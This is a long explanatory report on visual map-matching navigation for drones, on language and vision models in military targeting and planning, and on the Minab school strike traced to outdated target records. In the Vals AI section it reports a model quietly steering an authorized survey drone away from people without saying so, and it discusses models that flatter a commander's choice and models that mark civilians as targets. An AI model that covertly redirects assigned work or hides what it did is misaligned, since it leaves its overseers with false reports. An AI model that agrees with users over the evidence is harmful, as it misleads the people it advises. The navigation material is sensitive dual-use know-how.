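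*DECO* also comes closer than AnyVisLoc to measuring the effect of an outdated map. On OrthoLoC, a collection of images from Germany and the United States, a standard method located 64% of images to within 3 meters when the map came from similar photographs taken at about the same time. With maps from outside sources, such as public mapping services, it located 52%. Within 1 meter, the figures were 55% and 31%. The outside maps differed in both age and image type, so the effect of age alone is uncertain here too.

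### When the map has no heights

Height data matters because the camera views the scene at a slant. A point h meters above the ground, seen at an angle θ below the horizon, appears in front of ground h / tan θ meters farther away. For a 20-meter roof seen at 30 degrees, that is about 35 meters. Software that treats the roof as ground level will misplace the drone by a corresponding amount. Many height maps describe only the bare ground. Deng and Sentis (2026) note in *AeroMap3D* that such data gives correct positions for terrain but biased ones for buildings and other raised structures.

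A drone can sometimes work out its position without knowing the heights of the objects it sees. When its camera sees a roof corner, the drone must lie on a line across the map that starts at the corner and runs in the direction from which the camera saw it, whatever the corner's height. Several such lines cross at the drone's position. *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (Ye, Teng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to remove the unknown heights from the calculation. The method is weak over level ground, because a slight tilt of the camera changes the picture in nearly the same way as a slight sideways movement. The software therefore estimates the shape of the scene from the drone's picture and assumes flat ground instead if at least half of the matched points lie on a single plane.

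On AnyVisLoc, the new method located 88.4% of images to within 5 meters, compared with 66.2% when assuming flat ground and 97.2% when using accurate heights. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 74.1%, because the researchers had already narrowed the map to an area around the drone's true position. On OrthoLoC, where the ground was flatter, the new method did barely better than assuming flat ground (70.3% against 69.6%). It also made mistakes over farmland, where it sometimes failed to detect that the ground was level.

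### Building outlines and doubtful positions

Another approach ignores the map's colors and textures and matches only the arrangement of buildings, which doesn't depend on the season. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) presents software that outlines the buildings in each frame and stitches the frames into a small map. The software joins neighboring buildings into triangles and describes each triangle, together with the three around it, by its angles and size and by the shapes of the buildings. It then searches a public database of building outlines for similar groups of triangles and counts each match as a vote for a position.

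The software located all seven test flights near Denver when it searched 254 square kilometers, and five of the seven when it searched 452. A widely used image-matching network located none of them in either area. Terlizzi and Fathian counted any position within 100 meters as correct, although the final errors were between 4 and 41 meters. Seven flights is a small sample, and a system that worked only 65% of the time would still locate all seven about once in 20 tries. The tests also covered only flights around midday with the camera pointing straight down.

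The software needed an average of 43 key frames before its first correct answer in the 254-square-kilometer search, and a drone has to know whether to trust an answer before then. Like DSMAC's Block II, it could withhold a doubtful position, which is a form of abstention. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SASGeo*, propose a rule for this. If q is the probability that a position is false, the drone should accept the position only when

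q < cost of a missed correction / (cost of a false correction + cost of a missed correction)

If a false correction does 19 times as much harm as a missed one, a drone should accept a map match only when the chance that it is false is below 1/20, or 5%. A drone with good inertial sensors can use a lower limit, because skipping a correction does it little harm.

The rule needs a trustworthy value of q, which is hard to obtain for the same reasons that confidence scores are unreliable in target recognition. *SASGeo* would base it partly on the map's age, giving each road or building a weight that shrinks exponentially as the map gets older. So far Trukhina and Vashkelis have tested a simplified version in 220 trials on computer-generated maps. Matching the layout of roads, buildings and water found the right place about 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a method that used only a summary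 of each scene. The weights for how long features last, which the researchers chose by hand, made no measurable difference.

### Snow, night, empty ground, destroyed towns and old maps

Matching camera images to maps has had little testing in snow. One of Terlizzi and Fathian's seven flights took place several days after a snowfall. The software mistook patches of snow for buildings and lost the correct position after briefly finding it, but recovered it later in the flight. Fresh snow over a whole town would be a harder test.

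Map matching has worked surprisingly well at night, but under favorable conditions. For *Lights Out* (2026), Allen and Greeff flew a drone with a thermal camera after dark. Software labeled the roads, buildings and trees in the thermal images and lined up their edges with a labeled three-dimensional map. Over 6.5 kilometers of flight, the typical error was 2.18 meters after correction for a constant offset. However, the researchers ran the software after the flights, and it already had an estimate of the drone's position accurate to within 30 meters. They flew in June and early July and had photographed each site in daylight on the same date, so the maps were only hours old. *ScalLoc* (2026) introduces a new set of thermal images taken at a slant, because existing collections rarely allow tests of this kind with an ordinary satellite map. The Russian company Geoscan began trial use of a daytime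 system this year and plans to add a thermal camera for night flight, according to *Российские беспилотники научились ориентироваться без GPS и ГЛОНАСС* (2026).

Empty ground poses a more basic problem because it may not offer enough to match. Trukhina and Vashkelis name forests, deserts, snowfields and open water as examples. In the worked example, a plain wheat field might contain only 100 independent cells instead of 1,000. A 60% match would be only 2 standard deviations above chance, which is worse than the scrambled scene with 1,000 cells. More frames help only if they show something new. In *SatFix*, which used images rendered from Google Earth, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) cut the median error from 46 to 22 meters by using nine views instead of one, but every scene centered on a building.

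None of these experiments used a town destroyed by war, where matching by building outlines looks especially vulnerable. Each group of four triangles normally involves six buildings, so if shelling has removed 10% of the buildings at random, about 53% of the groups remain intact (0.9⁶). If it has removed 30%, about 12% remain. The voting can tolerate many broken groups, but how many is unknown. The software may also detect rubble as buildings. Roads and rivers would probably last longer as landmarks.

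Ukrainian military intelligence has described Susanin, the Geran drones' navigation system, but Fakti.bg's *Flash* notes that its accuracy in cloud, poor visibility or changed terrain is not public. Russia has fitted Susanin to several types of drone, which suggests that it finds the system useful.

Outdated maps can be replaced with newer ones, and Russia seems to be collecting the images to do this. Beskrestnov says that Russian drones photograph Ukrainian terrain every day, and he expects Russia to use the pictures in 2027 to guide large numbers of cheap cruise missiles. In UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases*, the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse says that this depends on the supply of navigation modules and on a database of images from different times of day. Ukraine can photograph the ground near the front in the same way, but for targets hundreds of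 kilometers inside Russia it has to rely mainly on satellite images, the kind of map that did much worse in the AnyVisLoc test.

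## Language and vision models in targeting and planning

Language models and vision-language models respond to whatever a user types, so one program can summarize reports, rank targets, draft plans and read images. By comparison, a recognition model finds objects, and map matching finds a position. Armed forces want language and vision-language models for their flexibility, but that flexibility also creates ways to fail that a recognition model doesn't have.

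*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a University of Oxford study, lists American military contracts for language models. Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3, generates courses of action, which are alternative plans for carrying out a commander's intent. Thunderforge, a project by Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft whole operations plans and orders and test them in simulated war games. Anthropic's Claude has run on a classified network since 2024, where its uses have included summarizing intelligence.

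Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The word "suggested" is ambiguous here. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over terms of use. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, cites a BBC report that defense platforms have dropped Anthropic's models, apart from some intelligence uses.

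### Why the same picture can get different answers

A recognition model chooses from a fixed list of labels, and the same weights and the same frame normally produce the same boxes. A vision-language model works differently. It cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines these with the user's request. Then it writes a reply in small pieces of text, roughly a word at a time. For each piece it calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If x stands for the picture and the request together, the probability of a reply made of pieces w₁ to w_n is

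P(w₁ … w_n | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(w_n | x, w₁ … w_{n−1})

Two runs on the same picture can give different answers because of the random draw. The wording of the request is part of the input x, so rewording it can change the answer even if the picture doesn't change.

The formula also helps to explain invented context, since each piece of the reply depends on the ones before it. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of calling a long, low building "barracks" and a 40% chance of calling it "school". If it draws "barracks", words that usually accompany barracks become more likely, and the reply may describe a guard post that isn't in the picture. Switching off the random draw makes the reply repeatable, but it may then include the guard post every time.

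Confidence thresholds and abstention are harder to apply to language and vision models. When a vision-language model marks a target, it typically outputs the coordinates as text, and if the operator asks for a confidence score, it generates that as text too. Developers can extract the probability of each token, but these probabilities measure how likely the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the target is there.

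Some specialists conclude that such models have no place in weapons. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that they vary in uncontrolled ways and lack reliable reasoning, spatial awareness and the ability to check their own work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, writes that they fabricate outputs and are often only 50% accurate. No single rate can hold for every model and task, though. In the satellite test described below, the rate of one type of error ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the model.

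### Models that agree with the user

Developers tune language models partly by asking people which of two replies they prefer. People often prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the tuning can teach a model to agree even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2026 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's military, warned that sycophancy could lead a model to confirm a choice a commander had already made and ignore the alternatives. It said this would make miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely, according to Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

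A newspaper's warning is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a hypothetical example shows how much harm it could do. An officer thinks there is a 50% chance that a building is an ammunition depot, and she asks the model what the building is. If the model answers "depot" for 90% of real depots and 10% of other buildings, that answer should raise her estimate to 90%.

Now suppose she asks the model to confirm that the building is a depot, and this wording makes it more likely to answer yes. It answers yes for 95% of real depots and 50% of other buildings. A yes should then raise her estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. If she treats the answer as an independent second opinion and still believes 90%, she will think the risk of error is one in ten when it is about one in three.

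A recognition model can't make this mistake, because its input doesn't include the officer's opinion. Neutral questions are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to ask when software fills in the request from a record that already calls the site a depot.

### The Vals AI study

The most detailed public test of current models on military images is Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). Vals is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models and whose customers include parts of the US government. Its researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers in November. They mainly wanted to know whether the models would agree to pick targets, but the results also show which targets the models picked.

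For the drone test, the researchers built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armored vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it to imitate attack, bomber and observation drones. An image-generating model then made the frames look more realistic, according to the Albanian outlet Albeu, and the researchers added real drone footage of the war from YouTube. They asked each model being tested to mark the military targets.

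For the satellite test, the researchers used real images from 2024 and 2025 of Minab, the Iranian town where an American strike hit a school in February 2026. The school stands beside a military compound, and a wall has separated the two for years. One image shows children on a playground. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell within its outline. They ran each model 32 times. The table gives results for six of the models when the researchers simply asked for targets.

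| Model | Drone images: responses marking at least one target | Minab: runs marking the school |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0% |

The drone column measures willingness and is a poor measure of accuracy, because many of the scenes contained real military targets. Several models wrongly marked ambulances, medics or surrendering soldiers, and Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 separate civilians in one scene, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

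The Minab column measures an error, which is marking the school as a target. Willingness to mark targets can't fully explain the results, since Kimi and DeepSeek were slightly more willing than Opus 5.5 on the drone images but marked the school about half as often. But it may explain some of the zeros, because a model that seldom marks anything will seldom mark a school. Such a model will also miss most launchers.

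With only 32 runs, the rates are rough estimates. Opus 5.5 marked the school 22 times, which is compatible with a true rate of about 51% to 82%. A model that never marked it could have a true rate of up to about 9%. At that rate, a headquarters that checked 1,000 similar sites might get about 90 wrong marks.

Repeating the question and taking a majority vote would not reliably help, because voting makes an error more common if the model already makes it in most runs. If each run independently has the same chance of marking the school, a vote of five runs would lower DeepSeek's rate from 31% to 18% but raise Opus 5.5's from 69% to 82%.

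Describing the same task in different terms also often changed whether a model complied and what it marked.

In a third test, each model looked at images from an observation drone and reported whether people were visible. After each positive report, the next image showed the same place after a simulated strike, with people lying motionless. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in round 7, GPT-6.1 Sol in round 9 and Opus 5.5 in round 18, while five other models completed all 30-plus rounds. Albeu reports that in a variant where the model also steered the drone, Gemini 4 Carbon began sending it only to places without people.

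Most people would welcome a refusal in a public product, but an army would find it hard to cope with a model that directed an authorized survey away from the people it was meant to find, without reporting that it had done so. The survey would look complete, and its users might conclude that the area was empty. A recognition model may also miss people, but not because it directs the search away from them.

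### What Vals did not measure

Vals did not measure how accurately the models would find targets in a deployed weapon, whether their choices complied with the laws of war, or how they would perform in real American military procedures. It also did not ask them to decide on strikes. Its researchers had no access to the versions that developers adapt for governments, and their test left out the legal checks and human review that real targets go through. The Minab results don't show that any of these models contributed to the actual strike.

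An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the study assesses Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real operation. That is fair, but image recognition is one of the jobs armies want done, and a reviewer who starts from a wrongly marked school has to notice the mistake. Anthropic also called the results unacceptable and said that today's leading models aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

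EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals considers general-purpose models currently impractical for live targeting, because they respond too slowly and need more computing power than a drone can carry. The study is therefore more relevant to a headquarters, where an analyst can wait a minute for an answer.

### Tasks that once needed experts

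Two months earlier, different tests had made models look much more capable. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) concludes that models can now do some military and intelligence tasks that only a small number of highly trained experts could do before. The open-weight models tested, whose weights anyone can download, were less capable than the best models but already capable enough to cause concern.

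Anthropic published these results as a warning about misuse, and an army could read them as a reason to buy the models. But all the models did worse as conditions became harder, and none could reliably complete some of the hardest tasks. Much of the work used simulated data, and Anthropic says nothing replaces testing real equipment. Its intelligence tests also did not closely represent locating someone on a thinly populated battlefield in near real time.

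These findings are compatible with those from Vals. A model can be excellent at extracting clues from a picture and still be wrong about who is using a building, because the picture may not show it. But the wall and the playground at Minab were visible, so missing information doesn't fully explain the marks on the school.

### The Oxford simulation

In planning, unlike in image reading, a model's earlier choices change the situation it must respond to. Drinkall tested this with three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a fictional air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every country could choose three actions from a list of 30. Half of the 30 were strikes, with five on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals.

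Each model played 30 simulations. Llama chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90.

Those averages are low compared with chance. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation, and random picking would produce about 42 civilian strikes. But the strikes were clustered in certain simulations. Gemini's average equals 27 civilian strikes across only five simulations, or more than five in each on average, and Llama's gives about the same number per affected simulation. Once one civilian strike had occurred in a simulation, more seem to have followed.

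Drinkall also used historical cases to estimate how many civilians each type of strike would kill. The average for strikes on civilian and mixed-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Summaries of earlier violence may have made the models more likely to continue with further violence, although a war between humans might escalate in the same way. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and he acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. The result is a reason to test planning models over many turns, but it is weak evidence of how often current models would choose to strike a hospital.

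### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since 2025, the US Air Force has compared planning software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The experiments pair software developers with the officers who would use their tools. It is unclear how many of the tools rely on language models, which would fail in different ways from a program that calculates routes and fuel by fixed rules.

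In the second experiment, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Pentagon said that after only two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as people. It also said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the official press release with remarks by a more cautious speaker at a conference days later, who stressed that a human has to decide whether a plan is right. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors in earlier Air Force tests.

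Subtle errors take a long time to find when software produces so many plans. If 70% of 6,000 plans are valid, the other 1,800 are not, and they may look no different from the valid ones. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need 100 hours to check an hour's output. Raising validity to 90% would reduce the number of bad plans to 600, but she would still have to check all 6,000 to find them. Fewer plans, each with its main assumptions stated, would probably help her more.

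The third experiment had better results. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, says seven teams of developers worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The software took under a minute to write plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, said his team had seen no hallucinations.

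This is strong evidence that software can help with some planning problems, and the comparison with people makes it more useful than most figures in this field. It also shows that human planners in a hurry are easy to outperform. But the 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for people in general. If all seven tools had a true rate of 90% and each wrote 30 plans, the best would score 97% or more about three times in four by luck alone. Correcting for this would still leave the software ahead of people, though perhaps by less than the headline figures suggest.

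Real operations would also be harder, because the organizers of an experiment know where the tankers and air defenses are. In the field, a plan based on an hour-old tanker position can be useless if the tanker has since left. Reports on later experiments mostly concern speed and teamwork. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, describes faster decisions in a follow-on event. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes a research leader saying that well-designed tools free up operators' attention.

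### Fewer errors, or different ones

More capable models seem to make fewer errors where software can check a plan against known facts, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel. The improvement is much less clear where a model has to judge what something in a picture is for.

Vals compared several generations of models on its satellite images. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of responses, so it marked the school in at most 6%. A year later, Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of responses and the school in 69%. The change resembles lowering a recognition model's threshold. For a user who wanted targets, the main error changed from omitting targets to including wrong ones.

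The Vals researchers link the change to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They say the new version lacks the earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but the two models differ in many other ways, including general ability, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Marking also doesn't always increase as models improve, since the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13% over the same period.

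People who check a model's output can also accept its errors. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that tests of a model by itself reveal little about what happens when officers under pressure have seconds to review each output. They would test the whole arrangement, including the data, the screen, the staff and the pace of work. They point to a Pentagon claim that new tools, including an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and they note that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. If a review that took 100 minutes now takes three, the time saved may have come from a tedious search through files or from the checking that used to catch mistakes.

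Finally, one model's errors can spread to others. Vals warns that although general-purpose models are too slow to guide a drone, they could label huge amounts of footage for training the small models that do. Armies have good reason to want this, because paying people to draw boxes around objects is expensive. But if the general-purpose model mislabeled an ambulance, a small model trained on its labels would learn the mistake, and a test that used labels from the same source would count it as correct.

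## Outdated records and unconnected databases: the Minab school strike

A person can also enter a wrong label that stays in a database for years before any software uses it. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site was still listed in the official American record as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful part of Iran's armed forces.

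### How a record becomes a target

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Analysts may write an entry many years before a war. To prepare a strike list, planners load the entries into Maven, which helps rank them. This used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in September by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

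Ranking doesn't make an entry more accurate. If a share c of sites changes use each year, the chance that an entry is still correct after t years without a proper check is

q = (1 − c)^t

Suppose that 1% of sites change use each year and that nobody has checked a list of 1,000 entries for seven years (all invented numbers). Then q, the share of entries that are still correct, is about 93%, and about 68 entries are wrong. Ranking the list only reorders it, so the same 68 are still wrong. If planners strike the top 200, about 14 of those will be wrong, unless the important entries were also checked more recently. Few of the 14 would be schools, since an old military site is more likely to be empty or to have a new military use.

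Software can find the wrong entries only if somebody programs it to compare each one with newer evidence. Collecting many feeds on one screen doesn't do this. For example, a recognition model that searches for missile launchers will not draw a box over a school or a barracks. The absence of a box therefore doesn't contradict an entry that calls the building a barracks, and the entry keeps its rank. The date of the last check would be a useful warning, but only if the ranking rules use it or a person looks at it.

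### MIDB and MARS

The United States keeps its official target records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, The Decoder reports. The DIA plans to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

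Manual upkeep takes a lot of staff time. If a database had 100,000 entries and each analyst could check five a day, one analyst would check 1,150 in a year of 230 working days. The agency would need 87 analysts to check every entry once a year. With 20 analysts, it would check each entry about once every four years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, says targeting declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

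In *Oops we did it again*, the newsletter author dolos suggests how an old error in a target database can survive a review. Analysts draw a single outline around a whole compound. Years later, a reviewer compares new imagery with the old, sees that most of the buildings are still there and marks the target "no change", although one corner has become a school. This is informed speculation, but it would explain how analysts could review the Minab site several times, as The Decoder reports, without anyone updating the database.

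A newer database would not necessarily have prevented this. Straight Arrow News reports that the outdated intelligence on Iranian targets came from both MIDB and MARS. Moving an old entry into a modern system may make it easier to search, but does not update it. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so analysts can store a correction where planners won't see it. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, the DIA did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

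### From naval compound to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base in one compound. By 2016 a fence stood between them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. Builders appear to have finished the separating walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and years of photographs online, according to a Reuters investigation that The Business Standard carried under the title *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

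In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database, which continued to classify the site as military.

According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, The New York Times reported in June 2026 that the satellite pictures used in targeting were seven years old and that the school was not visible in them. This is hard to reconcile with public images from 2018, which show the walls and soccer pitch that should also have been visible in 2019. The targeting pictures may have been older than reported, seven years old when someone last reviewed the target, or too coarse to show markings on the ground. The signs may also have been in the pictures without anyone recognizing them, in which case more recent pictures alone might not have saved the school.

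In late February 2026, talks between the United States and Iran broke down, and the administration ordered an overwhelming first strike. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, The New Indian Express reports. The IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

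In July CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Analysts had been unable to update all the records in time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

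The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the missiles hit the school at around 10:45 on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran, about an hour after the bombing campaign began. Bloomberg's sources describe two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while Just Security writes that the compound was struck three times. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the neighboring IRGC compound were the only places hit within 5 kilometers over the first three days, so a stray missile is unlikely. The weapons evidently worked and hit the building planners had chosen.

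### The death toll and the state of the evidence

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, identified victims by name and reconstructed their family trees. It counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Drop Site News reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers and put the toll at at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead and at least 123 children. Iranian state media give the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. Early American reports gave figures in between, such as 165 in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The count by name is the best documented, but it is a minimum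 and doesn't rule out the higher totals.

Anyone can check the site's physical history on commercial satellite images. There is also good evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike. NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had reached that conclusion, and Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with American strikes. President Trump at first blamed Iran without giving evidence, and the government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

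What happened inside the American system is less certain. The accounts of the 2019 note, the overridden warnings and the reliance on Maven all come from officials who spoke anonymously. Some of Bloomberg's sources took part in the Pentagon's investigation, so they were in a position to know, but they may also have had reasons to blame one office or another. The Pentagon has not published the investigators' report, so outsiders can't check these accounts against it.

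Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and in May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that by October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The elections have passed and the report is still unpublished. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is continuing.

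### Competing explanations

The reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school. People had classified the site as military more than ten years earlier, before Project Maven existed, and people approved the strike. Software may well have helped move the site up the list. Claude reportedly suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but that doesn't establish that the school was one of them.

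Semafor reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the strike on the humans who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. It adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. dolos also writes in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that it is much more likely the military made the mistake without AI's help.

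Old data put the school on the target list, and nobody removed it even though the proposed target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the error, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if all five relied on the same entry and the same old picture, their mistakes would not be independent. In the extreme case, they would all notice the error or all miss it, and the chance of missing it would be 50%. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage, as one would expect if the reviewers were relying on the same source.

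Bloomberg's sources also cite over-reliance on Maven. Some Central Command staff expected the platform to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

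Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work as specified while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't make. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who say AI-supported systems largely did what people had programmed them to do, while the humans may have been unable to keep up. Even if the software didn't malfunction, it remains an open question whether armed forces should have used it at that speed without a separate check on the data.

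The accounts from Bloomberg and CNN are harder to reconcile. Better warnings are an obvious remedy if staff were waiting for one that never appeared, but more warnings may achieve little if commanders overrode the ones that did appear. Both could have happened, for example if the flags were in the databases but not on the screens that most Maven users saw. Only the full report is likely to settle what happened.

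Haste could have made every other problem worse. Maven speeds up the preparation of a target list, but a person still needs time to study each site. If the number of targets rises tenfold, as CSIS says it did with Maven, and the checking staff stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the checking time. This is the most plausible way AI contributed to the strike, and it doesn't require any fault in the software.

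More time might not have been enough, though. Analysts had already had about ten years to correct the entry, and it stayed wrong through several reviews. Newser reports that American procedures call for rechecking targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Analysts can also check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target through an optional process called target vetting. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before attacking Iran, but it is unclear whether it used this process.

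The last explanation concerns staff. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), US forces had added checks over several years to reduce civilian harm, including teams that advised on the civilian surroundings of a target. About 200 people had worked on this mission across the Pentagon before Hegseth cut it by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of positions for the Iran campaign. No one from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning.

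Such a team would have mapped the civilian buildings around the target, and it might have found a school with its own website. Bloomberg's sources said it was unclear whether the review would have raised questions. Ten people working 12 hours a day for three days would have had 360 hours to study more than 1,000 targets, or about 20 minutes per target. That may be enough to look up a place on a public map, but not to investigate every building in a compound.

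The outdated record differs from the other causes because a correct one would probably have kept the school off the target list, even in a rushed campaign with too few staff and too much trust in Maven. Since the record was wrong, the military depended on somebody noticing the error, which the haste, the staff cuts and the misplaced trust each made less likely. Of the three faults, the main one here was missing support, because the system lacked current data and enough people to check it.

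### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new tools had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had caught or how many errors they had missed.

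Some targeting experts have suggested a simple automatic check that compares target lists with services such as Google Maps and sends any conflict to an analyst. This would have had a good chance of finding the Minab school, which had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. But the check would miss a rural clinic with no online presence, and an enemy who knew about it could list a real headquarters as a school. Public information is therefore better used as a reason to recheck a target than as proof of what a building is.

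Judging a building from a picture is harder. Several current models marked the school as a target in the Vals AI test, although a checking tool would use them to answer a different question. Semafor's view that AI would probably have avoided the error may be right for software that compares old and new pictures of the same place, but it is much less certain for software that has to decide what a building is for.

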